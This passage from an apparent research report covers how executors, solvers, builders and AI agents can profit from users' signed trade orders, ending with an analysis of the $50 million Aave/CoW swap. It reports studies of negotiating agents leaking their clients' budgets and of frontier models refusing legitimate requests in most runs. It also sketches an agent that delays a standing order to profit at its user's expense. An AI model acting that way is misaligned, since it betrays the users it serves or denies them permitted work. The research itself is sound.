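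Attacks are much rarer on rollups where a single operator receives all pending trades. Heimbach and colleagues found no persistent attackers on Arbitrum and only 1,889 sandwich attacks on Base. Users still have to trust the operator, which can read every pending trade.

### Trades that others can predict

One of the bots on Base apparently needed no leaked information. Three wallets followed a fixed routine, selling a similar amount of WETH for a different token about every two minutes, more than 230 times. The bot bought the token in a block just before each sale and sold it in a block just after. Heimbach and colleagues conclude that it predicted the trades, so hiding the pending transactions would not have stopped it. It made a profit on only 51% of its 239 attempts and grossed only $206.

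AI agents may be especially easy to predict, according to *When AI Agents Meet MEV* (Ye, Xu and Wu, 2026). An agent might check prices at fixed intervals, trade whenever a gap exceeds a threshold, and always use the trade size its formula recommends. Anyone can infer these rules from its past trades on the public ledger and buy before the agent signs its next transaction.

The agents in Ye and colleagues' model exploit price differences between blockchains. Some move funds through a bridge, a service that transfers assets from one chain to another. The transfer is visible on the first chain before the assets arrive on the second, so an attacker can guess the coming purchase and buy first. Ye and colleagues cite measurements by Öz and colleagues in which bridge-based trades took 242 seconds on average. Trades by firms that already held tokens on both chains took 9 seconds, leaving an attacker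 far less time.

Ye and colleagues tested randomization as a defence, but only in simulation. Their agent traded about every ten periods, and an attacker used the agent's last 20 trades to predict the timing and route of the next one. The researchers then added noise to the timing, size and route of the agent's trades, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Amount of noise | Attacker predicts both timing and route |
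|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 54% |
| 0.6 | 29% |
| 1 | 8% |

They conclude that moderate noise, from about 0.4 to 0.6, cuts exposure by over 50% with only a modest loss of profit. If exposure means the attacker's accuracy, noise at the low end of that range cuts it by slightly less than half. The attacker also used simple rules of thumb, so a better predictor might be more accurate with the same history.

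The price gaps come from data on 23,000 real swaps on three chains. Between Ethereum and Arbitrum, the average gap was 0.044%, or $22 on a $50,000 trade. An attacker who moves the price by 0.05% would therefore turn the agent's average profit into a loss.

### Whether negotiating agents keep a budget secret

An agent that bargains in ordinary language can reveal its user's limit in one sentence. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured how often this happens and what it can cost by testing 17 open-weight models on 1,435 scenarios each, including refund disputes, medical bills and second-hand sales. Each agent was given its user's limit and bargained with a scripted opponent. If the agent disclosed the limit, the opponent offered exactly that amount and did not change the offer.

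The models disclosed their client's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. In one, an internet provider had offered a $140 credit. The agent asked for $165 but added that its client would file a complaint unless the credit was at least $145, and the deal closed at $145.

Liu measured the effect of disclosure on a scale where 0 is a deal exactly at the user's limit and 1 is the best deal available. A careful rule-based agent averaged 0.70, but it averaged 0 when it followed the same strategy and added a sentence stating the limit. For two language models, forced disclosure lowered the score by about 0.3 in cases where they would otherwise have kept the limit secret and reached a deal. These are worst-case losses because the scripted opponent exploits every disclosure it detects.

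Checks on what the agent signs don't stop it from revealing the limit. Liu gave one model a software guard that blocked binding steps the user had not authorized. The guard prevented nearly all unauthorized agreements but had no effect on disclosure, because it didn't inspect the agent's messages. With 16 of the 17 models, agents revealed the limit more often than they broke it.

The models in that study had at most 120 billion parameters and ran with little or no reasoning. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 frontier models against opponents who probed for private facts, such as the lowest price a car seller would accept. Nine models mostly did what their users wanted, but leaked a private fact in 12% of runs on the original tasks and 18% on new ones. They revealed a private limit in 2% of runs on the original tasks and 9% on the new ones. Three other models leaked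 in only 3% and 1% of runs, respectively, but failed to carry out legitimate requests in 67% and 82%. Better prompts and additional training reduced one kind of failure but increased the other.

Telling an agent to keep secrets only partly prevents leaks. In *MAGPIE* (2025), which covers private information in general, explicit instructions reduced GPT-5's leakage from 35.1% to 25.0%, and GPT-5 leaked the least of the models tested. Sellers may be able to get personal details without negotiating for them. When Liu (2026) added two "recommended" fields to booking forms in *SovereignPA-Bench*, the share of runs in which agents sent an unnecessary detail rose from 2.4% to 58%.

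An agent can also reveal its user's budget without having been told it. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an AI buyer discuss headphones with an AI seller, while a third AI read the transcript and estimated the most the buyer would pay. In half of the 720 conversations, the buyer had a description of its user, ranging from a graduate student to a serious audiophile, but no dollar figure. In the other half, the buyer had a budget between $50 and $500 and strict instructions to keep it confidential.

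The estimate rose by $1.00 for every extra dollar of intended budget with the descriptions, but by only 21 cents with the confidential numbers. After the experimenters removed all information identifying the user from the transcripts, the figure for the descriptions was still 93 cents. The clues were in how the agent shopped, such as whether it hesitated over a $40 difference.

Alavi and Nozari themselves decided which budget each description implied, and used one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in every role. Their result shows that a model can recover what another copy of itself expressed, which may be easier than reading an unfamiliar agent. The seller also never used the estimates to raise a price.

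Even the proof that protected the traveller's ceiling would not hide a budget from someone who watches the agent haggle. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, gives the example of a buyer who offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The shrinking steps suggest a budget of about $3,000. In Rani's simulations, the buyer's offer in round t of T is

first offer + (budget − first offer) · (t/T)^α,

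where α sets how quickly the buyer concedes. Anyone who knows T and α can calculate the budget from two offers.

Rani trained three programs on simulated negotiations to predict buyers' budgets, which ranged from $2,000 to $8,000. The programs came within $300 of the budget in 82% to 83% of cases. Adding random noise, mostly to the early offers, reduced this to between 33% and 40%, though the programs were not retrained on the noisy offers. The noise also lowered the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 97% to 90% and raised the final price from 89% to 91% of the budget. Rani counts the price change as a slight improvement, but it means the buyer pays more.

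A leaked budget harms the user only if the other side exploits it, and ordinary models have been surprisingly bad at doing so. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) let AI sellers see the buyer's limit while the buyer had only a rough idea of the seller's. They ran 80 such negotiations with each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Buyers still captured 58% to 70% of the gap between the two limits, because the sellers conceded towards the buyers' low opening offers.

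Training can change this quickly. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) gives an example in which a trained seller faced three buyers with hidden budgets and similar opening bids. The seller concentrated on the only buyer that kept raising its offer, and sold to that buyer, which had the largest budget. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model to maximize its profit as a seller, and its prices rose by 35% or 47% of the gap between the limits, depending on the training method. With one method, the average price exceeded what the item was worth to the buyer. A signed ceiling would have blocked the sales above the buyer's limit, but the seller could still have charged the full limit.

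## Timing: the value of choosing when, or whether, to execute

A user who signs an order with a fixed price and a deadline gives the executor time to see where the market goes. The executor can fill the order and keep the difference if the price moves in its favour, or let the order expire if the price moves against it. This right is called an option in financial markets, where people normally pay for it.

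### What a deadline is worth

Suppose a user has ETH worth $100,000 and signs an order to sell it for exactly $100,000 at any time in the next day. Only one executor can fill the order, and it buys with its own money. If ETH has risen 3% by the deadline, the executor pays $100,000 for tokens worth $103,000. If ETH has fallen 3%, the executor does nothing, and the user still holds the tokens, now worth $97,000.

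If the executor had filled the order immediately, the user would have had $100,000 in both cases. By waiting, the executor leaves the user $3,000 worse off in one case and no better off in the other. If the two cases are equally likely, the user loses $1,500 on average and the executor gains the same amount.

Real prices can move by any amount. Assume that price changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of σ over one day. If changes in separate periods are independent, the standard deviation over T days is σ√T. For an order of size N, that is s = σ · √T · N in dollars. The executor collects the gains and avoids the losses, so the option is worth the average of the curve with every negative value replaced by zero:

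∫₀^∞ x · e^(−x²/2s²) / (s√(2π)) dx = s / √(2π) ≈ 0.4 · σ · √T · N.

With daily volatility of 4% and an order of $100,000, this gives:

| How long the executor can wait | Standard deviation of the order's value | Value of the option |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | $47 | $19 |
| 10 minutes | $333 | $133 |
| 1 day | $4,000 | about $1,600 |

A day is 144 times as long as ten minutes, but the option is worth only 12 times as much.

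The formula assumes that the signed price equals the market price (an "at-the-money" option), that nobody can predict the price, and that the executor can trade the tokens elsewhere at no cost. It also assumes that no rival can fill the order. The executor then does best to wait until the deadline, because filling early gives up the chance to back out. *The Free Option Problem of ePBS* (Mazorra, Öz and colleagues, 2025), a study of Ethereum blocks, finds that over very short intervals, volatility in practice grows somewhat faster than the square root of time. Figures scaled down from daily volatility, such as the $19, may therefore be too high.

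Most signed limits leave some slack. If the executor could make a profit of m by filling immediately, the option is worth

s · φ(m/s) + m · Φ(m/s),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area under it to the left. A user who accepts 0.5% less than the market price offers the executor $500 at once. The right to wait ten minutes raises this only to about $510, but the right to wait a day raises it to about $1,860.

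Competition can remove much of this value. If anyone can fill the order, an executor that waits may lose it to a rival, so each has to act as soon as filling is profitable. If executors instead bid for the exclusive right to fill it, they should be willing to pay roughly what the option is worth. The user then recovers the average loss through a better price, but still risks being left with the tokens when the market falls.

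### Last look in currency trading

Currency dealers stream prices to clients, who request trades at those prices. Under a practice called last look, the dealer may check the market again before accepting or rejecting a request. This protects dealers from clients who trade on outdated prices, but it also lets a dealer selectively reject trades when the price has moved against it.

Barzykin (2026), who works at HSBC, writes in *Dynamic slippage control and rejection feedback in spot FX market making* that institutional dealers now usually decide whether to execute as soon as the request arrives. The option still exists because the price the client chose is already slightly old and the dealer knows how the market has moved since.

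Barzykin compares two rules for when a dealer may reject a trade. Under the unrestricted rule, the dealer can reject any trade and keeps the whole gain from any favourable price move. Under the symmetric rule, the dealer sets a tolerance and rejects the trade if the price has moved against the dealer by more than that amount. If the price has moved in the dealer's favour by more than the tolerance, the dealer must accept the trade and pass the excess on to the client. In one calculation, the best cutoff for the dealer on a $1 million trade was $25 under the unrestricted rule and $43 under the symmetric one.

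| Move before the request arrives | Unrestricted rule | Symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|
| $60 in the dealer's favour | Dealer accepts and keeps $60 | Dealer accepts, keeps $43 and gives the client $17 |
| $30 against the dealer | Dealer rejects | Dealer accepts and absorbs the $30 |
| $60 against the dealer | Dealer rejects | Dealer rejects |

The calculation assumes a one-second delay and clients whose requests tend to come just as the price moves slightly against the dealer. The next table gives the results, with prices per $1 million traded. The spread is the gap between the dealer's buying and selling prices, and a client pays half of it on each trade. The client's cost is a rough estimate from Barzykin's figures. It assumes that a rejected client trades immediately at the new price and pays the same half-spread.

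| Rule | Quoted spread | Requests rejected | Client's average cost | Dealer's risk-adjusted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer must accept | $89 | 0% | $45 | 195.1 |
| Unrestricted | $53 | 33% | $42 | 201.7 |
| Symmetric | $71 | 17% | $45 | 199.4 |

A client who compares only quotes would expect to save $18 per trade with the unrestricted dealer, but after rejections the saving is about $2. The dealer does better because clients in the model respond to the quoted spread, so a tighter quote brings in more requests.

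Barzykin also models clients who send less business to dealers that often reject. Where this reaction is strongest, rejections fall to 6% under the unrestricted rule and 5% under the symmetric one, and spreads widen to $80 and $83. But a dealer with a bad record may quote tighter prices to attract requests and dilute that record, while rejecting a larger share of those requests. These results come from a model rather than trading records, and the modelled dealer has no reason to reject when delays are under a tenth of a second.

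### Auction winners who do not deliver

Blockchain auctions can create the same option. Solvers bid for an order, the winner gets the exclusive right to fill it, and the trade reaches the ledger some time later. If the price has moved against the winner by then, the winner may prefer not to fill the order.

Some auctions, such as UniswapX, exclude solvers that cancel too often. Watts, Sinesi and Greene (2025), in *Using "Failure Costs" to Guarantee Execution Quality*, object that a winner may still gain more by cancelling than it loses in reputation. If anyone can join the auction, an excluded solver can also return under a new identity.

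Their alternative gives nobody an exclusive right:

1. Each solver deposits enough money to cover its largest possible penalty and its network fees.
2. The auctioneer puts the bids into one transaction, highest first. The transaction has a limited amount of computation, and each bid reserves a share.
3. The ledger tries the bids in order until one solver pays its bid and fills the order. Lower bids never run, and their solvers pay nothing.
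4. Each solver that was tried and failed pays the difference between its bid and the winning bid, multiplied by its share of the computation. If nobody succeeds, each pays its whole bid multiplied by its share.
5. The user receives the winning bid plus the penalties.

Suppose ten solvers each reserve a tenth of the computation. The highest bidder offers $100 and fails, and the next offers $90 and delivers. The first solver pays a tenth of the $10 difference, so the user receives $91. If all ten fail, the order remains unfilled, but the user receives a tenth of every bid, which adds up to the average bid. The auctioneer can promise this minimum as soon as bidding closes. The penalty also makes it expensive for a solver to crowd out honest bids with bids it never intends to honour.

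A $100 bid that reserves a tenth of the computation risks a penalty of at most $10. On a blockchain with ten times the capacity, the same bid risks $1. Watts and colleagues count this as an advantage because solvers set aside less money, but the smaller penalty also makes backing out cheaper. For the $100,000 order and a 12-second delay, a guaranteed $10 penalty would lower the value of the option from $19 to about $14, while a $1 penalty would barely change it.

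The user therefore depends mostly on the next solver in line, which may also want to back out if the whole market has moved. In the proposal's model, solvers bid more than the order is currently worth because they keep the gains from favourable moves and pay little to escape unfavourable ones, so the user would recover part of the option's value. However, the model treats the solvers' valuations as independent. Watts and colleagues concede that real valuations move together, which probably makes the modelled bids too high. They report no results from live auctions.

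### Withholding a whole block

A planned change to Ethereum would give block builders an option over every transaction in a block. Today, most builders hand their blocks to a relay, a trusted intermediary that publishes the block once the proposer has accepted the builder's bid. The builder can't take the block back without the relay's help.

The change, EIP-7732, removes the need for relays. The proposer commits to a bid at the start of a 12-second slot, and the builder publishes the block's contents afterwards. *ePBS, distilled* (mike, 2026), a post on Ethereum's research forum, describes a design in which the transactions are due 6 seconds into the slot. The block's blobs, large packets of data that rollups store on Ethereum, are due at 9 seconds. If either is missing, the slot stays empty and none of the block's transactions take effect.

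A builder could therefore buy ETH from a pool in its own block, include a blob that nobody else has, and watch the price on an outside exchange. If the price falls, the builder withholds the blob and the purchase never happens. It owes its bid either way, so the bid doesn't affect this choice.

Mazorra and colleagues illustrate this with a past block by the builder Titan. They treat Titan and the arbitrage traders whose trades were in the block as one business. At the start of the slot, the block was worth 0.058 ETH to that business. The price of ETH then fell, and the block became unprofitable after about 3.5 seconds. By the end of an eight-second window, the loss was 0.064 ETH, which Titan could have avoided under the new design.

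They repeated this calculation for 1.88 million blocks from January 2024 to March 2025. Withholding would have been profitable in 0.82% of all these blocks, and in about 6% of those on 4 March 2025, one of the most volatile days. *The Free Option Problem in ePBS, Part II*, a post on the same research, puts the average value of the option at 3.67 ETH a day for all builders combined. The median was 0.84 ETH a day, but the option was worth more than 40 ETH on each of four volatile days. On one of those days, seven blocks accounted for more than half of that day's value.

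These figures could be too low, because the builders did not have the option when they made the blocks. With it, they would have reason to make larger trades, since they could cancel the ones that went wrong, and they could also sell the right to cancel. *An MEV Perspective on Glamsterdam* warns that traders might bribe builders to reverse losing trades. However, some of the largest trades in the data probably moved the outside price themselves, which inflates the estimates. The study also assumed that blobs were due after 10 seconds rather than 9. An option window of six seconds instead of eight lowers the share of profitable cases by more than a third. A newer way of distributing blobs might lengthen the window, because a builder could send most of the data early and hold back only the last piece.

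When a builder withholds a block, everyone else with a transaction in it has to wait for a later one, most often when prices are moving fast. The people who deposited tokens in the pool lose a trade that had turned out well for them. Ma, Monnot and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Free option problem* that builders might bid the option's price up to its value. But the proposer receives the bid, so competition would not compensate the users or the depositors.

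A builder that withholds a block also gives up whatever else the block would have earned. Titan, which gets only 15% of its block value from trades against outside exchanges, would have profited from withholding 0.66% of its blocks. Gigabuilder, a tiny builder that gets 85% of its block value from such trades, would have profited from withholding 23%. Mazorra and colleagues point out that encrypted queues and other measures that reduce ordinary MEV make withholding more likely, because they leave builders with less to lose.

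Fines would make builders withhold blocks less often, but would deter them less when withholding is most valuable. On 5 August 2024, a fixed penalty of 0.075 ETH would have cut the share of blocks worth withholding from 3.8% to 1.6%, but the total value of the option to withhold only from 48 ETH to 38 ETH. *Dynamic Penalties for ePBS*, which Mazorra co-wrote, proposes raising the penalty by 0.02 ETH after each missed block and lowering it by 0.0001 ETH after each delivered one. On the historical data, the share of missed blocks falls to about 0.3%, with an average penalty of 0.03 ETH. According to the post, withholding would still be profitable in the most extreme cases, when missed blocks do the most damage.

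Developers discussed this proposal in December 2025. By August 2026, according to mike, the teams that write Ethereum's software were hoping to rely on circuit breakers and on blacklisting builders that withhold. He notes that a builder can also withhold for an honest reason, for example if too few validators have voted for the proposer's part of the block, so a blacklist would have to distinguish honest from dishonest withholding.

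The change is part of the Glamsterdam upgrade, which went live on a test network on 6 October 2026, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Announcements* (2026). After a postponement, developers scheduled it for a second test network on 15 December, EconoTimes reported in *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026). The main network has no date yet, so these estimates are still predictions.

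### An AI agent with a standing instruction

No one seems to have measured yet how AI agents use the time that a standing instruction gives them, so applying the arithmetic above to them is an inference.

Suppose a user lets an agent buy tokens now worth $100,000 if the price drops to $95,000 or less within 30 days. A loyal agent would buy the first time the price reached the limit. An agent that can sell its own tokens to the user might wait until the last day. If the tokens are then worth $90,000, it sells them to the user for $95,000. If they are worth $105,000, it does nothing, even if they were below $95,000 the week before. Neither outcome breaks the mandate, which permits the agent to buy but does not require it to.

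With 4% daily volatility and no rival, this option is worth about $6,500. If the instruction expired after one day, the option would be worth about $200. A limit well below the market price therefore gives good protection for a day but very little for a month.

The agent gains from waiting only if it can take the other side of the trade or share the profit of someone who does. An agent that buys on the open market and charges the user the price it paid has no such reason to wait, though a seller might pay it a higher commission next week.

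These dollar figures don't carry over to ordinary shopping, where sellers set the prices and buyers can't easily resell. There the seller may hold the option. An airline that can see a standing instruction to buy a seat for $450 could keep offering the seat at $600 and fill the instruction only if nobody else has bought it by the deadline. The traveller may have passed up other flights while waiting.

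Shortening the deadline reduces the value of the agent's option, but less than proportionally. For an at-the-money order, cutting the deadline to a quarter of its length halves the option's value. A shorter deadline also makes the instruction more likely to expire before the price reaches the limit. For goods with a public price, the user can instead require the agent to buy the first time a named source shows a price within the limit. This removes most of the agent's choice over timing, and anyone can check compliance against the price record.

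The user could also set the limit relative to the market price at the time of purchase, for example no more than 0.5% above it. The agent then can't profit from waiting for the market to move, because the limit moves too. But the agent would have a reason to push up the market price just before buying, as HSBC's client alleged HSBC did in the dispute over the fix.

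## Routing and solver competition: who keeps the gap above the signed minimum

An executor that fills an order promptly still chooses where to trade and on what terms. When the executor is a solver, the signed minimum is often well below the best price it could get. The chance that another solver will offer more protects the user from receiving only the minimum. This protection works well when a close rival is bidding but can fail badly otherwise, as it did in March 2026, when a user of the lending platform Aave paid $50.4 million for about $36,000 worth of tokens.

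### From signature to settlement

CoW Protocol, UniswapX and 1inch Fusion are the best-known exchanges that use solvers. On all three, the user sees a quote, then signs an order with a minimum somewhat below it. The exchanges differ in how they choose who fills the order.

CoW collects signed orders into batches and auctions each batch to solvers. Some solvers are market makers that trade from their own holdings, while others look for the best route through public pools. Each bids what it can deliver. A winning solver sends a transaction to CoW's settlement contract, which takes the user's tokens, runs the route and pays the user, provided the payment is at least the signed minimum. *Incentives and Market Structure in Intent-Based Exchanges* (Zhang, 2026) lists two rule changes from 2025. Since May, a batch can have several winners, and since August, a solver earns a reward for a quote only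 if the solver later executes at least as well as it quoted.

*Execution Welfare Across Solver-based DEXes* (Yuminaga, Chen and Sui, 2025) reports that UniswapX requests quotes twice. Its servers collect non-binding quotes before the user signs and firm quotes afterwards. The solver with the best firm quote gets the right to fill the order. If that solver doesn't fill it, others can, at a price that gets worse for the user over time, down to the signed minimum.

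1inch Fusion uses a Dutch auction from the start. The order opens at a rate that favours the user, and the rate falls towards the signed minimum until a solver accepts the order.

### How the runner-up sets the price

Suppose a user wants to sell 10 ETH and signs a minimum of $19,800. After costs, solver A can get $19,990 for the tokens, solver B $19,970 and solver C $19,900.

If the solvers submit bids, A has to offer slightly more than $19,970 to beat B, and keeps almost $20. A falling price leads to the same result. A could accept at $19,990 but would earn nothing, so it waits until the price is just above $19,970, where B would otherwise accept.

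| Solvers taking part | What sets the price | User receives | Winner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | B's best price | $19,970 | $20 |
| A and C | C's best price | $19,900 | $90 |
| A alone | The signed minimum | $19,800 | $190 |
| B alone | The signed minimum | $19,800 | $170 |

When at least two solvers take part, the signed minimum doesn't affect the price, so the user could have signed $19,000 and received the same amount. A lone solver would keep every dollar the user took off the minimum.

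The example assumes that the solvers know each other's costs. A solver that doesn't know it is alone would probably offer more than the minimum. But the same solvers meet repeatedly, so one that suspects it has no serious rival can gradually lower its bids and see whether it still wins.

Even in a competitive auction, a solver that fills several orders together can give one user's surplus, the amount above the signed minimum, to someone else. Suppose a solver can get two orders a total of $40 more than their minimums. If the auction ranks solutions by total surplus, the solver is equally likely to win whether each user gets $20 of it or one gets all $40. Moving surplus between orders is called surplus shifting, and CoW's rules forbid doing it intentionally. A post on CoW's forum, *Recent surplus shifting issues involving CoW AMMs*, reports that one solver repeatedly moved surplus from users'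 orders to a CoW AMM, a liquidity pool that trades through CoW's auctions.

### Why a few solvers win most of the volume

Chitra and colleagues (2024) modelled how solvers decide whether to enter such a market and, in Zhang's summary, found that restricting entry can be best for welfare. The table above, where every additional rival helps the user or makes no difference, leaves out the cost of taking part. A solver has to pay for software, data and inventory before it knows whether it will win. If solvers can expect to share $50 of profit on an order and each spends $10 on competing for it, at most five can cover their costs. A sixth would also lower each solver's chance of winning, and so its incentive to spend money on finding a better price.

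Even fewer solvers can compete for large orders. A solver without inventory has to buy from pools, where the price rises with the size of the purchase. In a pool of 2,000,000 USDC and 1,000 ETH, a $1,000 purchase gets 0.05% less ETH than it would at the starting price, and a $100,000 purchase gets 4.8% less. A market maker that already holds ETH avoids this cost. If only one market maker is bidding, the next-best bid may be much lower, and the market maker can keep most of the difference.

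Yuminaga and colleagues found very different degrees of concentration on the three exchanges between August 2023 and February 2025.

| Exchange | Average daily volume | Share of the largest solvers |
|---|---|---|
| CoW | About $200 million | 25% for the largest, about 10% for each of the next five |
| 1inch Fusion | About $60 million | 80% for the top three |
| UniswapX | About $30 million | Over 90% for the top two |

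The market maker Wintermute was the largest solver on CoW and one of the two that dominated UniswapX. Solvers can also buy each other's technology. Blockworks reported that Barter, a CoW solver specializing in routing through pools, was taking over the code of Copium, a rival that had specialized in quotes from market makers.

### Do users get better prices than from a pool?

To test whether solvers improve on ordinary trading, Yuminaga and colleagues took trades from August 2023 to February 2024 and simulated each one separately in the largest Uniswap V2 pool and the largest V3 pool, deducting network and pool fees. V3 lets depositors concentrate their money around the current price.

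For trades between USDC and WETH, users of CoW, 1inch Fusion and UniswapX typically did better than in the V2 pool. Compared with the V3 pool, they typically did about the same or slightly worse, and only CoW users consistently did better. CoW's advantage was greatest on large trades, where users generally gained over 0.2% and occasionally close to 1.5%. Large trades gained around 0.05% to 0.1% on 1inch Fusion and between zero and 0.1% on UniswapX. Trades below 1 ETH on 1inch Fusion tended to do worse than in either pool.

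With PEPE, a much less widely traded token, the pattern reversed. Solvers beat the V3 pool by a wide margin but barely improved on V2, which held most of the PEPE. A trader who picked the better pool for each pair would therefore have gained little from solvers, except on large USDC–WETH trades through CoW.

The benchmark affects these results. Bachu, Wan and Moallemi (2024) had already studied price improvement on UniswapX and 1inch Fusion by simulating trades through Uniswap's router, which is harder to beat than a single pool because it can combine several. But they used prices from the end of the block, after the solver had traded. If the solver bought from the same pool, its own purchase would have raised the price in the simulation and made the solver look better. Yuminaga and colleagues avoid this by using the state at the start of the block.

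Neither method shows how much a solver could have paid, so neither measures how much the solver kept. Yuminaga and colleagues come closer by comparing solvers' prices with the next price on Binance, a large conventional crypto exchange. Users mostly got less than the Binance price on all three exchanges, and the shortfall was largest on UniswapX. However, the shortfall covers the solver's costs and risks as well as its profit.

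### CoW's change to solver rewards

CoW pays winning solvers a reward on top of anything they earn from the trade. Until 8 December 2025, this reward had a fixed cap. CoW then tied the cap to the revenue the winning solution brings the protocol, and introduced a fee of about 0.02% on trading volume. That fee brings in about 20 cents on a $1,000 order and $200 on a $1 million order, so the maximum reward now grows with order size.

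Zhang predicted that the change would help solvers with large inventories win more of the big orders, and tested this with 395 days of public data. The measure of concentration is the sum of the solvers' squared market shares, which is 1 for a monopoly and 0.1 for ten equal solvers. The table shows how much concentration jumped at the time of the change, with and without Rizzolver, the largest solver.

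| Order size | All solvers | Without Rizzolver |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | −0.086 | −0.085 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | −0.052 | −0.055 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | +0.025 | 0.000 |
| Over $100,000 | +0.085 | +0.036 |

Concentration fell for small orders and rose for large ones, and the ranking of the four size groups is the same without Rizzolver. If all 24 possible rankings were equally likely, this one would occur about 4% of the time. Concentration across the whole market rose from 0.176 to 0.241, roughly equivalent to going from six equal solvers to four. This rise depends almost entirely on Rizzolver. Without it, the jump at the time of the change shrinks from 0.055 to 0.004. About 22 solvers were active both before and after the change.

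It's less certain that the new rewards caused the shift. The timing fits, since the sharpest break in the period came two to four days after the change. Concentration on UniswapX also jumped that month, but 23 days after CoW's change and because of a different solver. In February 2026, CoW cut the fee on pairs of similar tokens, such as two stablecoins, to 0.003%. If the rewards were responsible, concentration among large orders in those pairs should have fallen. The estimate shows a fall but is too imprecise to rule out chance.

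Zhang's model also doesn't explain the shift as well as it appears to. In the model, solvers compete by offering the user more, so the fee can't change who wins because it is the same for everyone. But the reward is also the same for everyone, so by the same argument solvers would pass it on to users through higher bids, and the same solver would win as before. A bigger reward could still favour large solvers if it led them to hold more inventory or pursue orders they used to ignore, but the model doesn't cover either response.

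Zhang found no detectable change in the average price users received, which rules out a large effect. But the study could reliably detect only changes of about 0.07% or more, which is over three times the new fee and equals $140,000 a day on $200 million of daily volume. An average over all orders could also hide a loss on large orders, where concentration rose.

### The trade of 12 March 2026

The user who lost $50.4 million had deposited USDT, a dollar-tracking token, with Aave and wanted to switch the whole deposit into AAVE, the platform's own token. Aave's website passed CoW a fill-or-kill order, which a solver must fill completely or not at all.

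The first problem was the quote. According to The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems after $50 million DeFi swap* (2026), three solvers responded. The best quotes would have returned AAVE worth $5 million to $6 million, already a loss of about 90%. But an outdated limit in CoW's code rejected any quote that needed more than 12 million units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computation. Only one quote passed, for about 329 AAVE.

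Aave's website set the limit by deducting a 1.21% slippage tolerance from that quote, and the user signed a minimum of 324.95 AAVE. Rekt's *Price Impact Kills* mentions a displayed quote of fewer than 140 AAVE, but 329 less 1.21% matches the signed minimum almost exactly. The website also warned of a 99.9% price impact and required the user to tick a box accepting a possible total loss. Aave's records show that the user did so on a mobile device.

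Solvers could still correct the bad quote in the auction by offering more than the minimum. One of them, which CoW calls Solver E, found a much better route and won two auctions in a row. Neither of its transactions appeared on the ledger, even as a failed attempt, so it apparently never submitted them. Solver E then stopped bidding. Solver B won the third auction, although its bids had become worse each time, according to Live Bitcoin News' *CoW Protocol Breaks Down $50M Aave v3 Trade Disaster*.

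The same article reports that the best quote needed about 20 million units of gas, more than Ethereum allows in a single transaction, so removing CoW's outdated limit would not have made that route usable. If Solver E was attempting the same route, this might also explain why it never delivered, but CoW was still investigating when it published its post-mortem.

The winning route had two main steps. The solver first exchanged the USDT for 17,957.81 WETH on Uniswap, then spent all of it in an AAVE–WETH pool on SushiSwap that held about $73,000.

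The first step of the transaction alone appears to have lost around $12 million. The user paid about $2,808 per WETH, while Coin Metrics' *A $50M DEX Swap With a $36K Outcome* values the WETH at $38.2 million, or about $2,127 each. Ehsan1579 (2026), a blockchain researcher who traced the transaction step by step in *50 million USDT exchanged for 35,000 USD AAVE*, nonetheless considers the first step normal.

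The second step lost nearly all the rest. The SushiSwap pool held 331.63 AAVE and 17.65 WETH, so no payment could have bought more than 331.63 AAVE. By the pool's formula, about 860 WETH would have bought the signed minimum. The other 17,100 WETH bought just over six more AAVE.

The pool paid out 331.31 AAVE. The user received 327.24, which is 0.7% more than the signed minimum. The remaining 4.06 AAVE, worth about $450, stayed in CoW's settlement contract. Every check passed, and according to CryptoSlate, CoW's first statement said the transaction had followed the terms of the signed order.

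### A trade placed afterwards

The SushiSwap pool now held almost no AAVE and nearly 18,000 WETH, so the first person to sell AAVE to it would make a fortune. A bot did this in the next transaction in the block.

Coin Metrics calls this a sandwich attack. It says the bot borrowed 14,175 WETH, bought 128.57 AAVE on the exchange Bancor to push up the price before the user's trade, and sold the AAVE afterwards. But it also says the bot did all of this in a single transaction, and a single transaction can't run both before and after the user's trade.

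The ledger data show that the bot traded only after the user, which is known as a backrun. According to Ehsan1579, the user's trade was the first in the block to touch the SushiSwap pool, and the bot's transaction came immediately after it. The amounts confirm this, because an earlier trade in the pool would have changed both of them. With SushiSwap's 0.3% fee, the pool's formula gives 331.305 AAVE for the user's WETH if nobody has traded in the pool since the previous block, and the pool paid exactly that. After that trade, the formula gives 17,929.77 WETH for the bot's 128.57 AAVE, which is exactly what the bot received.

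The bot paid only about 18 WETH for its AAVE, judging by the amounts that Ehsan1579 and Coin Metrics report. It kept 4,824 ETH and paid 13,088 ETH to Titan, the firm that built the block, to place its transaction directly after the user's. According to Rekt, the same bot made another $2.6 million from the price distortion on Uniswap.

| Who gained | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Titan | $34 million to $35 million, of which $1.2 million went to Lido, whose validator proposed the block |
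| Trading bots | $12.5 million to $13 million |
| People with deposits in the pools | $3.5 million |
| Aave | $110,368 in fees, which it offered to return |
| The solver | Less than $1,000 |

The figures come from Rekt and from DL News' *A crypto user accidentally swapped $50m for $37,000*, which includes its own analysis of the ledger. They are approximate, partly because the sources value ETH at different prices.

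The solver that chose the route made only a few hundred dollars from it, so profit is a poor explanation for the choice unless the solver shared in the bots' gains, and neither DL News nor Ehsan1579 reports such a link. Titan and the bots made large profits, but they took only what the user had already lost to the pools. The user would have received the same 327.24 AAVE if nobody had traded afterwards.

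CoW suspects that the transaction leaked before it reached the ledger. The solver had sent it through a private channel, but Etherscan gave it a label that normally appears only when a transaction has been in the public queue. A leak would help explain how the bots were ready in the same block, but not the user's loss, because the bad route was already part of the transaction.

### The two post-mortems

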